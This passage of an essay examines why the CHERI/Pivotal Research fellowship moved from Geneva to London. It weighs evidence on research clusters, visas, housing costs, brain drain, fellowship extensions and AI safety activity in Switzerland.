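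If Burga was a 2022 fellow, he counts towards field retention but not regional retention. He was hardly a loss to Switzerland, though, because he was studying in America and could have done most of the fellowship from there. His shorter biography, IFP's *Tao Burga*, lists several earlier jobs but not Pivotal. A search based on such biographies would miss him even though he stayed in the field.

The Cambridge initiative's successor, ERA, has published profiles of six former fellows but warns that they are not a representative sample. One came from a Danish university, studied nuclear risk in Cambridge and later became a data scientist at the European Commission's research centre. Another, a Princeton graduate, was a fellow in Cambridge when she wrote a report on the United Nations' role in governing AI with collaborators from the Simon Institute in Geneva. At least some of Geneva's expertise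 was therefore available to people who spent their summer in a hub.

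## Why did the fellowship move to London, and what is the case for concentrating talent?

CHERI became Pivotal Research because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. Nederlof moved into an advisory role, and Häberli became co-director with Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical research at ERA in Cambridge. The first London edition ran for nine weeks from 1 July 2024. Pivotal Research hosted 15 fellows that year, six fewer than CHERI had in 2022.

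### The organisers' reasons

When Pivotal announced the move on the EA Forum, a reader called Oscar asked why. Oscar acknowledged that London had more existential-risk projects, which meant more people to meet and better access to mentors. But Oscar said that ERA and MATS already ran similar programmes, and that fellowships in mainland Europe were more neglected.

Pivotal Research largely agreed with these points. Its main reason for moving was "Switzerland's comparatively small GCR network". It wanted to immerse fellows in a rich intellectual environment and thought London offered one, especially at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. Pivotal had also learned from running fellowships outside the hubs that fellowships alone were "not a great vehicle to build a new GCR hub", because they are seasonal and can do little to keep people in a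 place for long.

It conceded that mentor access was not a major concern, because it expected most mentoring to happen online wherever the fellows were. It still saw "significant value in diversification" and was considering future projects outside the hubs.

A small network makes the summer less useful to fellows, whatever they do afterwards. Poor retention, however, is a reason to leave only if the fellowship was meant to build a Swiss hub, which CHERI had never publicly promised. The case for London therefore depends mostly on whether fellows learn more there or find better work afterwards.

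Pivotal published no figures with its answer, so nobody outside the organisation can check its view of retention. That view is still worth taking seriously, because it comes from people who had run three Swiss summers and knew many of the alumni.

### Does it help to work near other researchers?

If mentors mostly work online, London's advantage has to come from the other people in the building. A fellow whose experiment keeps failing might mention it at lunch to someone who tried the same thing last year, and learn in ten minutes that it cannot work. To arrange a call about it instead, the fellow would have to know whom to ask.

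The best-known evidence for this kind of benefit comes from research on inventors. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) studied 109,846 inventors in the United States. The ten largest clusters held 69% of inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Inventors who moved to a city with many others in their field produced more and better patents. Moretti concluded that clusters made inventors more productive and greatly increased the country's total innovation.

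A correlation alone would not establish this, because inventors may move to a big cluster just as their careers are taking off, and a good local university might both attract inventors and raise their output. Moretti tried to rule out such explanations with an event study, which compares inventors' output before and after a move, and an instrumental variable, which isolates changes in cluster size that should be unrelated to other local causes of patenting.

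In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Michael Wiebe reports ten problems with Moretti's study and considers two of them major: the event study used the wrong model, and the instrumental variable had a coding error. With both corrected, the results are null, according to his summary in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026). Cluster size and patenting are still positively correlated, but clusters may not be the cause. The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's study, has accepted Wiebe's comment.

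Suppose each researcher gets 5% more done whenever the number of researchers in the same city doubles, and that Geneva has 16 researchers and London 256. London is four doublings larger, so someone who moves there from Geneva gets about 22% more done. The 15 who stay in Geneva become slightly less productive, together losing about 7% of one person's output, but the researchers already in London gain slightly more than that in total. The field's total output therefore rises, although Geneva has one fewer researcher. If the true effect is zero, which is compatible with Wiebe's results, Geneva still loses the researcher but the field gains nothing.

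Even Moretti's original finding would be limited evidence about a fellowship. The patents in the study date from 1971 to 2007, when people collaborated online much less. Inventors who change city usually stay for years, while a fellow has nine weeks. But fellows are beginners and may gain more from the people around them than an experienced engineer would. There may also be a minimum size below which a place offers very little. A fellow studying how to detect engineered viruses might find three people in London who know the subject and nobody in Geneva, and this would matter even if thirty such people were no more useful than three.

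The joint survey gives some reason to doubt that fellows need to spend a whole summer together, but it counted contacts with other fellows. An organiser can bring fellows to any city, while it is much harder to bring London's other researchers to Geneva.

Working in one place could also make people think alike. If fellows, researchers and grant-makers all eat lunch together, a mistaken assumption they share may last a long time, and a fellow hoping for a job has some reason not to question it. This may be part of what Pivotal meant by the value of diversification, though it did not elaborate. But a programme elsewhere helps only if its people think differently. CHERI shared funders and some recruitment channels with the hub programmes, so the newcomers it found through university newsletters were probably a better source of fresh views than its location.

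### Employers, visas and policy contacts

A fellow in London can meet potential employers without travelling. The UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind are both there, and both supply mentors to Pivotal and have hired its alumni. Employers may learn more about a candidate from a few conversations over a summer than from an application form.

Many foreign fellows, though, face a legal obstacle to taking a job in Britain after the fellowship. Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) said they could enter as academic visitors, in some cases without a visa. At the border they might have to show that they would leave, for example with a return ticket or proof that they had a degree to finish. The guide was not meant for people who planned to take a job before or after the fellowship on the same entry, or to stay longer than six months. Someone who receives an offer in August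 would normally have to go home and apply for a work visa.

Since Brexit, this has applied to most Europeans too. A German fellow in Geneva would have had a much easier legal route to a Swiss job than to a British one, if a suitable Swiss job had existed. Fellows from India or Kenya face serious restrictions in both countries. Some hub programmes help with entry, such as ERA, which offers visa support for its Cambridge fellowship, but fellows still need an employer willing to sponsor them for a later job.

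With the move, fellows also lost easy access to Geneva's diplomats, but they gained a city with a national government and a public institute that tests AI models. This was probably a good exchange for most AI researchers, but probably not for someone studying the Biological Weapons Convention. Pivotal's subjects in 2024 were technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, so only a minority of fellows are likely to have lost much.

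### Shared offices and the cost of housing

Programmes at LISA can share an office with others in their field, which is hard to arrange in a small place. LASR Labs also runs its 13-week AI safety programme there, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Groups that share a building can split the cost of rooms and meals, and the office stays busy after any one cohort leaves. In Geneva, CHERI could offer desks at a policy hub, but there was no neighbouring fellowship in the same field.

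The obvious drawback of London is the cost of housing. Pivotal gives fellows who do not already live there £2,000 towards housing, on top of a stipend of £6,000 or £8,000 depending on seniority. The housing money comes to about £220 a week for nine weeks, probably less than a short let costs in much of the city, so fellows are likely to spend some of their stipend on rent.

This argument is weak for Switzerland, because Geneva is about as expensive as London and somebody had to pay for CHERI's free rooms. It is much stronger for somewhere like Cape Town, whose organisers made it themselves.

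### Was London already served?

Oscar's objection has become stronger since 2024. Five programmes start between 11 and 19 January 2027, so someone offered places on all five can take only one. LASR Labs starts in London on the 11th. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and Pivotal's winter fellowship start there on the 18th, the same day as ERA's programme in Cambridge. MATS, now based in both Berkeley and London, starts on the 19th.

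But selective full-time programmes like these accept only about 3–10% of applicants, according to a guide cited by cleverhack. If even a tenth of those turned away could do good research, another 25 places in London would be useful despite the crowding. Low acceptance rates are imperfect evidence for adding places, because many people apply to several programmes and each rejection counts separately.

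Established programmes in well-known places also find it easier to attract applicants, and a strong cohort draws applicants to the next one. Pivotal is now far more selective than CHERI was, but London does not explain all of the change. Interest in AI safety has grown enormously, and Pivotal has put more money into recruitment. In 2024 it paid $100 for a recommendation if it then contacted the candidate and the candidate was successful. By 2026 it was offering $1,000 per successful recommendation.

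None of this helps people who cannot leave home. Pivotal Research's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* allows remote participation only in exceptional circumstances. But a parent in Zurich would have had this problem even before the move, when CHERI started requiring fellows to spend two months in Geneva. The 2022 format, with eight days in person, suited such people much better. Part-time remote programmes still exist, and cleverhack puts their acceptance rate closer to 20%.

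### Is it always a loss when people leave?

Even if London draws researchers out of Switzerland, research on brain drain suggests that Switzerland may still benefit. In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of skilled emigration, mostly from poorer countries, and concluded that the chance to emigrate often increases the number of skilled people at home.

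Their clearest example is nursing in the Philippines. The United States made more visas available to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, and about 27,000 Filipino nurses left for America. Over the same period, nearly 114,000 people qualified as nurses in the Philippines, about 87,000 more than left. Some would have trained anyway, but enrolment rose when visas became easier to get and fell when they became scarcer, so the prospect of an American job probably explains much of the increase.

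A fellowship in London could affect Swiss students in a similar way. If 100 of them spend months learning about AI safety to apply, and 3 get in and never come back, Switzerland still has 97 people who know more about the subject than before.

The 97 may not be of any use to the field. The Philippines gained because its nursing schools could expand quickly, and a nurse who stays can work as a nurse. Batista and colleagues point out that people who train for jobs abroad do not always find work at home that uses their new skills. Without local jobs in AI safety, most of the 97, including perhaps some at Google in Zurich, would presumably become ordinary software engineers.

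The financial benefits of emigration hardly apply to Switzerland either. Skilled migrants from poor countries often more than double their incomes and send money home, whereas a Zurich graduate who takes a research job in London may well take a pay cut. The transfer of knowledge is more relevant. Emigrants pass on ideas and contacts, and some return with experience they could not have got at home. In this field, for example, Kidd funded the first TARA course in Australia.

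The same review found that departures can harm research in the home country in the short term. This could be serious in a tiny field: if a city has four people who can supervise student projects and two of them leave, the next students have half as many supervisors, and it may take years before anyone comes back. Emigration seems least harmful where many others can replace those who leave, which was not true of existential-risk research in Geneva.

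### Pivotal since the move

Pivotal has enlarged its fellowship and has run two cohorts a year since 2025. The April 2026 call by Häberli and colleagues describes nine weeks at LISA for about 25 fellows, who each meet with an outside mentor and get help from a research manager every week. Pivotal has also stopped matching fellows with mentors after selection, so applicants now see the mentors and their research interests before they apply (Häberli and Tilman, 2025, *Applications Open*).

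The extensions most directly address Pivotal's complaint that fellowships are seasonal. In March 2025 Pivotal was still exploring the idea. By November it reported that about 70% of recent fellows had continued with full funding for up to six months. However, Pivotal's advert with Harvard's careers service gives the figure as 70% of those who applied for an extension. If that is right, the share of all fellows was lower unless everyone applied. The acceptance rate for extensions in the next cohort was about 90%. On either definition, a large share of fellows now have a good chance of staying in the programme for around eight months.

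The standard programme is also getting longer. Häberli (tobias h on LessWrong) has announced 15 weeks of funded research in London, starting in January 2027.

Pivotal does not seem to have run any programme outside a hub since 2024, despite saying that it was considering some. When it added a fellowship in biodefence (protection against outbreaks that prevention has failed to stop), it held that in London too, from August to October 2026, for at least 20 fellows. Several of the advertised mentors work in America, including at MIT and Boston University, so here too the fellows did not need to be in London to work with their mentors.

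### Could extensions have worked in Switzerland?

CHERI's 2022 fellows finished on 28 August, just before the Swiss academic year began. With six more months of funding, some could have stayed until the end of February, long enough to finish a paper and apply for a PhD in Zurich or Lausanne. If CHERI had also run a winter edition, fellows would have been in the country for most of the year, and newcomers would have met people who already knew the work.

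At the 2022 stipend of CHF 750 a week, extending one fellowship by 26 weeks would have cost CHF 19,500. Extending 15 of the 21 fellowships, about 70%, would have cost CHF 292,500, more than twice what the whole cohort received for the summer, before office and staff costs. CHERI could have started with three or four fellows for well under CHF 100,000, but so few people would hardly have made up for a small network.

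Swiss residence rules would have limited the choice of fellows. EU citizens can stay in Switzerland fairly easily, but most people from elsewhere may spend only 90 days there in any 180-day period without a longer-term visa or permit. That is enough for an eight-week fellowship but not for an eight-month one. London has a similar problem, since a nine-week fellowship with a full extension lasts longer than the six months covered by Pivotal's visa guide.

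Extensions would probably have solved the seasonal problem for a few fellows each year but only postponed the retention problem, because those fellows would still have needed jobs when the money ran out in February.

### Year-round work in Switzerland today

Swiss universities now offer some such jobs. In February 2026, EPFL advertised a postdoctoral position on AI alignment and safe AI, which included work on Apertus, a Swiss language model (EPFL, 2026). EPFL and ETH Zurich have also founded a national AI institute (ETH Board, *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*). The institute covers AI in general, so it may create few posts on catastrophic risk. But the EPFL position suggests that researchers can get paid for safety work within a general AI programme, without effective altruism funding.

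Student groups and events help people enter the field. Safe AI Lausanne, an EPFL student association, organised a discussion called *AI Horizons* that drew 72 people. The speakers included two EPFL professors and the co-head of the Simon Institute. In its 2024 strategy, EA Switzerland listed Swiss AI safety camps and Pivotal among the projects it wanted to support, even though Pivotal's fellowship was leaving Switzerland.

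The largest gathering is the Zurich AI Safety Day. *Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026) reports that more than 200 people and 20 organisations attended the first one in 2025, and that a two-day successor with over 300 participants was planned at ETH Zurich for November 2026. A conference shows local interest, but it is even shorter than a fellowship and may help people leave. The four organisations named from the 2025 event, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research, are all based in Britain or the United States.

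There is no evidence that CHERI helped to start any of this. Its alumni may be involved, but the announcements do not mention it.

People who leave Switzerland do not always go to a hub. Maksym Andriushchenko, who was a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL, now leads the group described in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*. The group works on making AI agents safer and testing what they can do. Tübingen is a German university town far smaller than London. A permanent research group can employ people all year and train them for several years, so it is a more promising way to build up a region than a summer fellowship, if someone qualified will move there and an institution will pay for it.
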